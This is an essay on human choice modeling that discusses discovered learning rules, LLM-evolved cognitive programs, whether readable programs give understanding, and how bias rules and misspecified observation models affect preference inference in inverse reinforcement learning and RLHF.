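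The test depends on identifiability. Suppose that time pressure halves η from 0.1 to 0.05 in people who take money at face value. The share who gamble drops to 62% in the first problem and 56% in the second. If η had stayed at 0.1 and ρ had fallen to 0.92 instead, the shares would be 62% and 54%. It would take about 1,800 choices on the second problem for the two-point difference there to equal two standard errors. In a smaller experiment, the researcher might wrongly conclude that time pressure changes how people value money.

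### A discovered learning equation

A parameter's meaning in a discovered model also depends on whether the search found the right form. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) searched for an equation that describes how expectations change. Participants inspected 100 phones from an imaginary factory, one at a time, and after each one estimated the probability that the next would work. The true probability drifted during the task. The first study had 455 participants and the second had 177.

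The search started with 26 candidate terms, including the estimate Q, the outcome r (1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one), their squares and products, and terms that fade over time. It removed terms for as long as the fit hardly suffered, and ended with the same form in both studies:

change in Q = a × r − b × Q²

In the first study, a was 0.11 and b was 0.24. In the second, they were 0.10 and 0.17. (LaFollette and colleagues print the left side of the equation as the new Q, but their analysis makes sense only if the left side is the change in Q.) The equation accounted for about 20% of the variation in both studies, compared with 14% and 17% for the standard learning rule.

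With the squared term, Q stops rising at √(a/b) even if every phone works, because a = b × Q² at that point. With the first study's values, that is 68%. If 80% of phones work, Q settles at about 61%, and if 20% work, at about 30%. Under the standard rule, Q would settle at the true rate each time. As the squared term implies, participants whose estimates were above √(a/b) lowered them on average after seeing a working phone, by 17 percentage points in the first study and 9 in the second.

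However, noisy reporting could also produce this drop. Someone who believes that 70% of phones work but carelessly moves the slider to 90% will probably give a lower answer next time, whether or not the next phone works. The search could have represented this pull toward the middle with a plain Q term, so the fact that it selected Q² instead is some evidence against this explanation. A long run of phones that all work, which LaFollette and colleagues suggest, would be a stronger test. If people's estimates approached 100%, the limit at √(a/b) would be wrong.

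The exponent of 2 does not seem to describe individuals. When the researchers let it vary, the fit improved for 61% of participants in the first study and 78% in the second. The average exponents were 1.52 and 1.43, with standard deviations of about 0.8. An exponent of 1 would make the equation linear. The exponent and b can also compensate for each other. For example, when Q is between 30% and 70%, 0.24 × Q² and 0.17 × Q^1.5 differ by less than 2 percentage points.

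With only two possible outcomes, the data also can't show whether people value rewards nonlinearly. The model would use only two points on any value curve, and the parameter a would absorb the difference between them. LaFollette and colleagues acknowledge that they would need graded rewards to distinguish nonlinear valuation from nonlinear learning.

The equation's form did transfer. The researchers substituted it for the standard rule in the models from nine published datasets, re-estimated a and b for each dataset, and got a better BIC in eight. Most of these tasks were quite different from inspecting phones, so the result is good evidence that the new form captures something the standard rule misses. But because the researchers re-estimated a and b each time, the result doesn't show that a person's a and b are stable.

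One of the reanalyses comes close to a test of selective influence. In an experiment by Wouter Kool and colleagues, participants could plan ahead or rely on habit, and the rewards were sometimes five times as large. The model has a parameter for how much each person plans. With the standard learning rule, higher stakes had no significant effect on this parameter (p = 0.68). With the discovered rule, they significantly reduced it (p = 0.004), and the model fitted better. LaFollette and colleagues had expected less planning, reasoning that high stakes are stressful and planning brought no advantage in this task. But both analyses used the same choices, so whether the stakes affected the planning parameter depended on the learning rule. A selective-influence result is therefore only as trustworthy as the rest of the model.

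### Models without a learning rate

The standard learning rate may not correspond to any step in how people learn. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) collected 617,871 choices from 862 people. Each person repeatedly picked one of four options whose payoffs drifted between about 1 and 100 points. The researchers replaced parts of a conventional model with neural networks, much as Peterson and colleagues had for gambles, and checked which replacements improved predictions for new people.

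| Model | What it can use | Typical probability given to a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | A fixed equation for updating Q, and a tendency to repeat choices | 60.6% |
| Flexible updating | Any function of the reward and the old Q | 60.8% |
| Context | The same, plus the Q values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory | The reward and a flexible memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
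| Unconstrained network | Everything, in any combination | 68.3% |

Making the update equation more flexible hardly helped, so a better formula for the learning rate would not have closed the gap. The memory model did as well as the unconstrained network, even though it keeps rewards and past actions in separate modules. It computes each new value directly from the latest reward, in a way that depends on its memory of earlier rewards, and doesn't use the old Q at all.

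One pattern in the choices counts against running averages. Suppose an option has just paid 60. With a starting estimate of 50 and α = 0.5, the standard rule values the option at 62.5 if the previous payoff was 80, and at 52.5 if it was 40. It therefore predicts that people are more likely to stay after a fall from 80 to 60 than after a rise from 40 to 60. Participants were more likely to stay after the rise, and the memory model reproduced this.

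In a neural network, individual weights are not identifiable, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every prediction the same. Eckstein and colleagues instead interpreted the main directions in which the model's memory varied. They called the largest one reward sensitivity, because it controls how strongly differences in reward affect the new value. This sensitivity rises slightly after large rewards and falls slightly after small ones, so the model still includes gradual updating, but it applies to the memory instead of the values of the options.

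The evidence for this variable goes beyond predicted choices. People responded faster when their estimated reward sensitivity was high, although the researchers had not trained the model on response times. They also found similar memory patterns in repeated fits and recovered them from simulated data. When they changed the memory inside the model, the values shifted, but they did not intervene on a person's memory. A selective-influence test might give people a distracting memory task. If the model's memory stands for theirs, the distraction should weaken the influence of earlier rewards more than it changes the response to the latest one.

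The variable describes changes within a person better than differences between people. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one network to everyone, and they acknowledge that it can capture individual differences without representing them explicitly. Some of what looks like memory might therefore be the network inferring the type of player.

### Adding what people say

In Xie and colleagues' think-aloud study, 72 participants talked through 19 choices between gambles. A language model proposed programs for each person, and the researchers scored the programs on ten choices the model had not seen. They ran the search ten times per person with the transcripts and ten times without, and kept the best program from each set.

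Xie and colleagues grouped the winning programs into three main families. "Integrated utility" programs calculate a value for each gamble and then compare the gambles, "explicit comparator" programs calculate the difference between two utilities, and "rule-based" programs apply conditional rules. Using the transcripts changed the model for 69.4% of participants, most often from explicit comparator to integrated utility. It improved prediction for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

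The 69.4% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the family would change if the researchers repeated the search on choices alone. If each search picked one of three equally common families at random, 67% of participants would change family. The families probably weren't equally common, and the search was surely not random, but measuring how much of the change the transcripts caused would require a second set of searches without them.

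It can also be impossible to tell the first two families apart from choices alone. For two options, the softmax rule depends only on the difference between their utilities. Given the same utilities, a program that passes both to the rule and one that subtracts them first will therefore predict the same choices. Only other evidence, such as what people say or where they look, could favor one of these programs as an account of someone's mental steps. The better predictions are easier to accept, but they may come from different utilities rather than from the structure that separates the two families.

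### When a parameter need not stand for anything

An instrumentalist would reply that a parameter can be useful without standing for anything in the person. Eckstein, Master and colleagues' 2022 results partly support this. A person's learning rates did not carry over well between tasks, but they still summarized similar behavior in different tasks. A high learning rate after rewards was associated with repeating a rewarded choice in both the butterfly and box tasks, and a high learning rate after non-rewards was associated with abandoning an unrewarded choice in both the box and key tasks.

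How far the reply goes depends on what someone wants to do with the parameter:

| Use | What it needs | Does the instrumentalist reply cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting more choices in the same task | Accurate predictions, even if the parameters are not identifiable | Yes |
| Comparing groups in the same task | Identifiable parameters and good recovery | Yes, if the difference is only a summary of behavior |
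| Predicting the same person's behavior in another task | Values that carry over, or a rule for how they change | Only where researchers have tested the transfer |
| Changing a process in order to change behavior | Evidence that the parameter tracks that process | No |

A clinic could, for instance, use a learning rate to predict which patients will drop out of treatment, provided that the prediction holds up in new patients. The clinic would not need to know whether the number measured learning, memory or attention. But suppose that a therapist saw a low learning rate after failures as a general weakness and taught the patient to react more strongly to failure. In the 2022 study, people with higher learning rates after non-rewards did better in the key task and worse in the box task, so this training might help the patient in one situation and harm her in another.

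## Can people understand and apply the discovered rule?

The therapist who trains a patient to react more strongly to failure may read the learning rule correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Understanding a rule involves at least four abilities: knowing what each symbol or step does; working out by hand what the rule predicts in a given case; deriving a prediction that nobody has checked, such as a pattern to look for in a new experiment; and using the rule to make a decision, such as the order in which a game should give rewards. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Many people who can read the softmax rule could not apply it without a calculator, and a nurse can follow a flowchart without knowing why it works.

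Researchers often assume that a model written as a program is easy to understand. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), for example, calls such models "inherently interpretable" because they are expressed as code.

### Does understanding require an intelligible theory?

The philosopher Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, the kinetic theory holds that a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone can reason from this, without any equation, that heating a gas in a sealed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often,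 and the pressure must rise.

On de Regt's account, intelligibility depends on the scientist's skills as well as on the theory. He also requires an explanation to be consistent and fit the evidence. He does not require the theory to be true, because he thinks scientists have gained understanding from theories that later proved false.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty," a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than being unable to see inside the model. She compares two opaque neural networks, one that identifies skin cancer from images and one that supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors already had good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to the disease, but no comparable evidence supports the claim about faces.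 The second network may be responding to grooming or to the style of the photograph.

De Regt's view allows that a clear, accurate program could provide understanding even with no independent evidence behind it, while Sullivan's implies that it would provide little. Sullivan's view fits better with the distinction between a predictor and an explanatory theory, since being able to read a program is no evidence that it captures what produces the choices. But a readable program may make evidence of that easier to collect, because researchers can see what the program implies and check for it.

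### CogFunSearch

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) introduced CogFunSearch, which uses a language model to evolve programs that learn from reward. The language model edits a Python program, and the system fits the new program's parameters to each person or animal and scores its predictions on other sessions. High-scoring programs go back into the prompt for further editing.

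According to a summary on the website Deep Paper, the data came from 862 people choosing among four options, 20 rats choosing between two ports, and 347 fruit flies choosing between two odors. For each species, the best programs predicted choices better than the leading expert-written model. The program for humans let the values of options drift toward their average and counted the trials since the person last switched. The program for rats included terms for habit and the gambler's fallacy that researchers had already proposed, but when it updated the value of the chosen option, it also changed the value of the other one.

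Accounts differ on how the programs compare with neural networks. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), an early version that covered only rats, reported that a simple neural network significantly outperformed the discovered programs. Deep Paper describes the final programs as closing most of the gap, with the networks still slightly ahead. A later paper by many of the same researchers states that earlier searches using language models had not matched neural networks on this kind of data, so the final programs probably narrowed the gap without closing it.

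The early version also reported that prompts describing the dataset and suggesting reinforcement learning led to better programs than uninformative prompts. Familiar concepts in a discovered program may therefore come from the prompt as well as the data.

### DataDIVER and the price of a short program

That later paper, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), describes DataDIVER, which first evolves programs for accuracy alone and then evolves shorter ones. The researchers applied it to five datasets from people, rats, flies and monkeys, and used only half of the subjects in each dataset for the search.

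On the other half, the programs evolved for accuracy beat the expert-written models every time. The typical probability they gave to a person's actual choice was 5.8 percentage points higher, and for the animals the gain was between 0.5 and 1.4 points. They did about as well as recurrent neural networks overall, slightly better on three of the five datasets but 0.9 points worse on the human one.

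These accurate programs were too long and repetitive to understand easily. One example kept track of 20 changing quantities. To shorten them, DataDIVER uses *Halstead effort*, a measure of how hard a program should be for a programmer to understand:

effort = [N × log₂ n] × [(n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)]

Here N is the total number of symbols, n is the number of distinct symbols, n₁ is the number of distinct operators (such as + and =), N₂ is the total number of operands (variables and constants), and n₂ is the number of distinct operands. If we ignore parentheses, the standard learning rule Q = Q + α × (r − Q), where r is the reward, has nine symbols, seven of them distinct, and an effort of about 84. The rule Q = r has an effort of about 2.4. The score does not depend on what the symbols mean, so renaming Q "happiness" would not change it.

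In the second stage, DataDIVER searched for the program with the least effort that stayed above a minimum accuracy. The researchers set three minimums, each defined as a share of the best program's improvement over the expert model.

| Program | Share of the improvement it had to keep | Average effort, relative to the accuracy-only program | The researchers' own experience of reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
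| Accuracy only | – | 100% | Very long and repetitive |
| High minimum | 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| Medium minimum | 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| Low minimum | 50% | 9.8% | Readily understandable |

The shortest programs took about 59% as much effort as the expert-written models, and nearly all the programs at every level predicted better than those models. But the programs the researchers found easiest to read were allowed to lose up to half of the improvement. The last column shows the judgment of specialists who had built the system, so it is weak evidence of how easily a psychologist from another field could read the programs.

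### One rule, step by step

The human data come from the four-option task that Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues had modeled with neural networks. Kasenberg and colleagues combined the main ideas from several discovered programs by hand. In outline, the resulting rule does the following after each choice:

1. It sets the value of the chosen option to the reward just received, discarding the old value.
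2. It updates a running average of recent rewards, whichever options paid them.
3. It moves the value of every other option part of the way toward that average.
4. It strengthens the tendency to repeat the chosen option, and resets this tendency to zero for the others.
5. It converts the values and the tendencies to repeat into probabilities for the next choice.

Suppose all the values and the running average start at 50, and someone picks the same option twice, earning 80 and then 60. The option's value is now 60. If the average moves halfway to each new reward, it goes to 65 and then to 62.5. If the other options' values move a fifth of the way to the average each time, they go to 53 and then to 54.9, so the chosen option leads by 5.1. If the rewards had been 40 and then 60, the chosen option would again be worth 60, but the others would be worth only 49.7, and its lead would be 10.3. The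 softmax rule with η = 0.1 gives the chances of choosing the same option again (ignoring step 4, which has the same effect in both cases):

| Rule | After 80, then 60 | After 40, then 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning rule, α = 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| Discovered rule | 36% | 48% |

A reader can meet de Regt's test by seeing the general result without doing the arithmetic. Each new reward erases the previous one from the chosen option's value, but the earlier reward continues to raise the values of the alternatives. High rewards before the latest one should therefore encourage people to switch.

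The discovered rule's row also matches the pattern that Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues found in people's choices. Their memory model also reproduced that pattern, but someone would have to run it to find out.

### How strong are the new predictions?

Kasenberg and colleagues looked for two such patterns in the human data. They first estimated how the reward from each of the previous ten trials affected the chance of repeating a choice. The most recent reward made people more likely to repeat their choice, while earlier rewards for the same option made them more likely to switch, as the discovered rule implies. The expert-written model did not produce this pattern.

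Their other prediction concerned runs of repeated choices. In most models, the tendency to repeat an option builds up gradually, so the longer someone has stuck with an option, the more likely they should be to return to it after trying another. Under the discovered rule, one different choice erases that tendency. In the data, the chance of returning rose with the length of the run up to about five choices and then fell.

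Both patterns are real features of the dataset that the standard models miss, and reading the programs led the researchers to them. They are weaker tests of the rule, because the programs had evolved to fit choices from the same experiment. The analysis of runs also combined all the participants, including the half used in the search. Only two of the evolved programs contained the reset in step 4, and the researchers put it in the combined rule partly because it reproduced the pattern in the runs, so the rule's match to that pattern can't count as a successful prediction. Kasenberg and colleagues call their models candidate hypotheses and say that the ultimate test is a new experiment with very different data.

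The monkey data suggest one such experiment. Monkeys chose among three images, and a new image occasionally replaced an old one. Earlier models included a novelty bonus in a new image's expected reward. The bonus therefore had to fade at the same rate as other reward memories, and the models underestimated how strongly monkeys first sought out new images. Eight of the nine shortened programs tracked novelty separately from expected reward. If monkeys do the same, researchers should be able to find separate brain signals for the two, and perhaps disrupt one without the other.

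### The code and the story about it

A program usually comes with a verbal account of what it does, in its variable names, comments or a separate description. The names are often there because researchers asked for them. The prompt in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* tells the language model to give parameters names "descriptive of their role in the code" and to explain unusual computations in comments, though neither the names nor the comments affect the program's predictions.

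DataDIVER has a language model rewrite each short program to make it more readable, then checks that the new version behaves like the old one by comparing their outputs on the same 100 random sequences of ten trials. Of 43 programs, 41 passed. This is good evidence that rewriting did not change what those programs compute, but a program with a comment that describes the computation wrongly would also pass.

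AutoCog also does not check whether a theory's verbal description matches its program, as Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge. Even a description that matches the program can mislead. AutoCog's theory of coin-flip choices included a counting rule that had hardly any effect, and a description that mentioned the rule would suggest that it mattered.

Even experts can misread a short program. Kasenberg and colleagues first thought that the programs for human behavior learned the value of a chosen option gradually, by correcting errors. They did not discover that the programs were effectively overwriting the old value until they made automatic changes to the code, such as deleting a line or replacing a variable with zero, and measured how much each change reduced accuracy. The mistake is easy to make because the formula Q + α × (r − Q) looks like gradual learning, but when α = 1 it equals r, and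 the old value disappears. In a rat task, the programs typically contained both a system that planned ahead and one that did not, yet removing the second usually made little or no difference to accuracy. Someone who only read the code might have reported that the rats used two systems.

Researchers could also test the description by giving it to programmers who have not seen the original code, asking each to write a program from it, and comparing the new programs' predictions with the original's. If several of these programs disagreed with the original, the description would be leaving out something that matters.

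### Experiments on people

Researchers made these judgments of readability by reading their own models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested other readers in a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a weight and adds up the results. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw the weights or only the model's estimate. The versions made essentially the same predictions, so any difference in participants' performance came from how the researchers presented the model.

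People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely when doing so would have helped. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as a one-bedroom with more bathrooms than usual. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

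These models predicted apartment prices, and the participants were not scientists trying to explain anything. In a closer test for choice models, psychologists would receive either a discovered program or a neural network with nearly identical predictions. They would then try to forecast choices in new problems, find a planted error, and design an experiment on which the model would fail.

There is better evidence that people can use a discovered strategy to make decisions. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (2021), Julian Skirzyński, Frederic Becker and Falk Lieder used reinforcement learning to find good planning strategies for a task in which people pay to uncover rewards on a map before choosing a route. An algorithm called AI-Interpret turned these strategies into short decision rules, which participants saw as flowcharts. One such rule might be to check the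 final destinations first and stop after finding the largest possible reward. The flowcharts improved people's planning in three types of problem, and in a separate experiment they worked better than practice with feedback.

But following the flowcharts was tedious. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues found in *Boosting Human Decision-making with AI-Generated Decision Aids* (2022) that people understood step-by-step instructions in plain language more easily. Automatically generated instructions also improved people's performance at planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage. Rewording a rule can therefore make it easier to use without changing the strategy.

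The strategies in these experiments describe how people should plan, and they helped because many participants were not already planning that way. A rule can therefore be easy to follow and very useful without explaining what people do on their own. Skirzyński, Yash Raj Jain and Lieder later applied a similar method to the strategies people actually use. Readers found the resulting verbal descriptions about as understandable as those written by researchers, though this does not show that the descriptions are correct.

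### Is usability a condition of explanation?

One argument that people must be able to understand a discovered rule for it to count as an explanation is that explanations are meant to help someone see why something happened. A model that nobody can follow has not explained the behavior to anyone. De Regt's account supports this argument because it makes understanding depend on what scientists can do with a theory.

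The difficulty is that people's ability to understand and apply a model can change while the model and the choices it describes stay the same. A program that baffles a psychologist today might be clear to her after a programming course. It is more natural to say that the program was correct or incorrect all along, and that she can now understand it, than to say that the course made it a correct account of how people choose.

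How easily people can use a rule doesn't determine whether it explains behavior. The rule that people favor the gamble with the higher expected payoff is easy to understand and apply, but people often depart from it. Now suppose that choices depend on 20 changing quantities, and that experiments have confirmed the effect of manipulating each one. A program that tracked all 20 would meet Woodward's condition for explanation, even if nobody could work out its predictions without a computer. It would also meet Craver's condition if each quantity corresponded to something in the person. But an explanation must be usable to be communicated, and usability also helps researchers find the tests that could turn a predictor into an explanatory theory.

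A long program can be useful even if people understand only parts of it. Kasenberg and colleagues often could not fully understand the programs that kept at least 90% of the improvement, but they could usually get testable ideas from parts of them. Researchers can also use a short program as a summary of a long one, provided they report where the two disagree. They lose little by reasoning with the short program if the disagreements are small and scattered. But if the disagreements are concentrated in one kind of situation, such as the first few choices after a large loss, the longer program already shows that the short one is inaccurate there.

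## How would a discovered bias rule be used to infer what people want?

Value learning runs a choice model in reverse, from a person's choices to her preferences. For this a machine needs an *observation model*, which gives the probability of each choice for any preferences she might have. The observation model can include a *bias rule*, which describes how choices depart systematically from what would best serve the person's own preferences. The inference follows from Bayes' rule:

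P(preferences | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences, rule) × P(preferences)

The last term is the *prior*, which is how likely the machine considers each set of preferences before it sees any choices.

By default, researchers apply the softmax rule to reward, a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality in *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers rewards from sequences of actions. Developers also use it to train language models on people's comparisons of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that an answer's reward then serves as its value, and a parameter β corresponds to η. The rule allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

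### A taste for risk or a distorted probability

Suppose a machine watches someone choose 100 times between 12 for sure and a 10% chance of 100, and she takes the gamble 67 times. The gamble's expected payoff is 10, so with η = 0.1 the softmax rule predicts that a person who values money at face value will take it 45% of the time.

An observer who assumes that she treats 10% as 10% can explain the extra gambling only by what she wants. If 12 is worth 12 to her, then 100 must be worth about 190, which fits a utility proportional to x^1.3. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × 190 = 19, and the predicted rate of gambling is 67%. If the observer starts with even odds between this taste for risk and plain money-seeking, the 100 choices raise the odds to about 18,000 to 1 in favor of the taste for risk.

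Another observer assumes that people weight probabilities as in prospect theory, with the formula w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ) used in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026). With γ = 0.61, people treat a 10% chance as if it were about 19%. Someone who values money at face value would then treat the gamble as worth 19 and take it 67% of the time. Someone with the taste for risk would take it 92% of the time, and the same choices now count against that explanation by more than 10 billion to 1.

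| | Undistorted probabilities | Prospect-theory weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred value of 100 to her | 190 | 100 |
| Predicted rate of gambling | 67% | 67% |
| Value of the gamble at its true probability | 19 | 10 |
| What the machine picks for her | the gamble | the sure 12 |

Both observers are nearly certain because each has considered only one rule. If she wants money but overweights small chances, the machine that gambles for her loses her an average of 2 per gamble.

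Tung and colleagues tested both kinds of observer on simulated people, who compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, the observer that allowed for it made steadily better choices as the data grew, while the expected-utility observer remained worse. The expected-utility observer did best when the simulated people followed expected utility, because the other had extra parameters to estimate. The researchers have not yet tested real people. Their score compares the observer's choice with the one the simulated person would have made, so an observer scores well by reproducing that person's choices, biases included. The score does not measure whether correcting a bias would serve the person better.

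### What a wrong observation model costs

Steinhardt and Evans explained in 2017 that an observer can also be wrong about what a person can do, what she knows, or what she is planning. Someone who walks to a closed café probably wanted a drink, but an observer who assumes she knew it was closed might infer that she wanted the walk.

In Steinhardt and Evans's main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last day. They used two models to infer her preferences from this record. The first assumed that she chose optimally apart from softmax noise. After six days, it put a very high probability on her valuing the finished paper less than avoiding the work. When she finished, its estimate returned only to about where it had started, because the best explanation it allowed was that her choices were very noisy. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting,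 in which people give disproportionate weight to immediate costs and rewards, and it never put a high probability on Alice not caring.

A model can predict behavior accurately and still be wrong about what a person wants. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every time, but a few small errors elsewhere in the model would bring its accuracy below 99%.

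Some errors do no harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming the wrong amount of softmax noise only rescales the inferred reward. If the observer assumes η = 0.1 and the true value is 0.05, every difference in value comes out half as large, and the machine still ranks the options correctly. (The guessing that may explain some of the noise in online choices is less harmless, because it shrinks strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones.)

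Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless. An observation model tolerates an error if the real person behaves as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function, and otherwise it does not. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all ways of acting in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that only three kinds of change, alone or combined, preserve this order:

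- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- adding a bonus for reaching a state and taking it back when the person leaves (*potential shaping*);
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

Ignoring probability weighting in the 12-or-100 example is harmful because it reverses the order of the two options. Moving reward between outcomes is safe only while the probabilities stay the same. A reward of 100 for winning the gamble and a reward of 10 for entering it have the same expected value when the chance of winning is 10%. If the chance rises to 20%, the reward for winning is worth 20, while the reward for entering is still worth 10. An error that was harmless where the machine learned a person's preferences can therefore become harmful if the probabilities are different where it acts on them.

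Even a tiny error in predicted behavior can make the inferred reward very wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They showed that for any dataset there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose true reward parameters are more than 70% of the greatest possible distance from the inferred ones. The researchers construct this person by changing her behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

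They also proved a more encouraging result, which requires *strong log-concavity*. This means that as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward at a rate of at least some constant c. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the divergence is how much worse the observer's model scores on average −ln p than the true probabilities do.

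If the unknown parameter is η times the difference in value between two options, c is 0.09 for a single choice with choice rates between 10% and 90%. A model that predicts 57% when the true rate is 50% has a divergence of about 0.01, so the squared error in the parameter is at most 0.22. With η = 0.1, the observer could misjudge the difference in value by up to 4.7. For the money-seeker, the sure 12 was better than the gamble by only 2, so this bound would not ensure the right choice.

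Hong, Bhatia and Dragan tested how the accuracy of an assumed model of behavior affects the error in the inferred reward, using simulated biases and data from 10 people playing a moon-landing game. The error fell as the assumed model approached the true behavior. With the human data, however, they treated a policy trained to imitate the players as the true behavior, and improved the assumed model by blending in increasing amounts of that policy. A discovered model can predict behavior better while describing the wrong process, so the error in the reward inferred from it may not fall in the same way.

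Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that squared distance is a poor measure of error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite decisions, while multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a large distance but changes no decision. They instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all ways of acting in the same order, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This is compatible with Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's more encouraging theorem, which applies only under log-concavity. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan describe a simple navigation problem in which that condition fails, so researchers would need to check it for each rule they use.

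### When a bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a known irrationality can make behavior more informative. A perfectly rational money-seeker always takes a sure 12 over a gamble worth 10, and would do the same if the gamble were worth 2. Someone who follows the softmax rule takes the gamble 45% of the time when it is worth 10 and 27% of the time when it is worth 2, so an observer can also infer from her choices how much she prefers the 12.

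Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments and gave the observer the correct model of each. For seven of them, the observer made better inferences when the agent was irrational to some degree than when it was perfectly rational. The exception was the bias based on prospect theory, so the finding is less encouraging for gambles than for other decisions.

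They also simulated drivers who each had one of four possible reward functions. An observer would need 1.39 nats of information to tell the four apart. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gave 0.70 nats, because she left the road to overtake only if she cared enough about speed. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead gave only 0.004 nats, because she merged in much the same way whichever reward function she had.

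The benefit depends on knowing the bias. An observer who wrongly assumed softmax noise could do worse than one who ignored the behavior and kept the prior. But assuming the right kind of irrationality with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming softmax noise. In the 12-or-100 example, the machine doesn't need the exact strength either. It will correctly choose the 12 for the money-seeker as long as it assumes that a 10% chance feels like at least 16%.

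*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends this work to people who are still learning what to do. If an observer assumes only that a person's average loss from mistakes shrinks toward zero, it can generally infer only which action she prefers in each situation. If it assumes softmax noise, it can also put an upper limit on the error in the inferred rewards, which depends on how often she visits each situation. But the paper points out that softmax noise describes limited human reasoning poorly, since a person who followed it exactly would have to know the value of every action.

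### Giving biased answers less weight

A machine can also use knowledge of a bias simply to discount the evidence. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability D that a person's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β separately for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls once D exceeds it. When β is near zero, the softmax rule predicts an even split whatever the person wants, so her answer barely affects the inferred reward.

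The researchers used questions with known correct answers and simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model trained with the adjusted β answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Models trained with one β for every comparison fell to about 1.7%. Changing that fixed β made little difference, as expected if it only rescales the reward. The method also depended on how reliably the judging model detected the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for biases it detected over 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for those it detected less than 55% of the time.

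This approach doesn't require an equation for the bias, but it throws away information that a correct bias rule could use. In the 12-or-100 example, a very low β would leave the machine close to its prior, while under the weighting rule the same choices are strong evidence that she values money at face value. Calling an answer biased is also much easier when a question has a correct answer than when someone chooses a gamble. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

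Other researchers use a bias rule to match people's bias rather than correct for it. *Humanline* (2025) applies prospect-theory weighting to the training of language models so that the outputs used in training reflect the probabilities people perceive.

### Learning the bias and the preferences together

Researchers could try to learn a bias rule from the same behavior they use to infer preferences, instead of choosing the rule in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated agents that moved around grids containing rewards and penalties. Some agents were optimal, while others were shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted. The researchers trained a neural network to model how an agent planned, and adjusted the assumed rewards until the network's predictions matched the agent's moves.

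The method needs an extra assumption, because an agent that pursues a reward perfectly moves just like one that perfectly avoids the opposite reward. Shah and colleagues therefore either supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks or started the network as an optimal planner. They measured the share of the possible reward that a machine would obtain by acting on the inferred rewards. Across 12 kinds of agent, the averages were 89.5% with known rewards and 86.4% with the optimal starting point. The average was 79.7% for a network built on the assumption of softmax noise and 67.0% for one built on the assumption of perfect rationality.

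The results for the optimal agent show how far predicting behavior and inferring preferences can come apart:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly in new layouts | Share of possible reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Learn everything together, with no extra assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn everything together, from an optimal starting point | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn the planner first, from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
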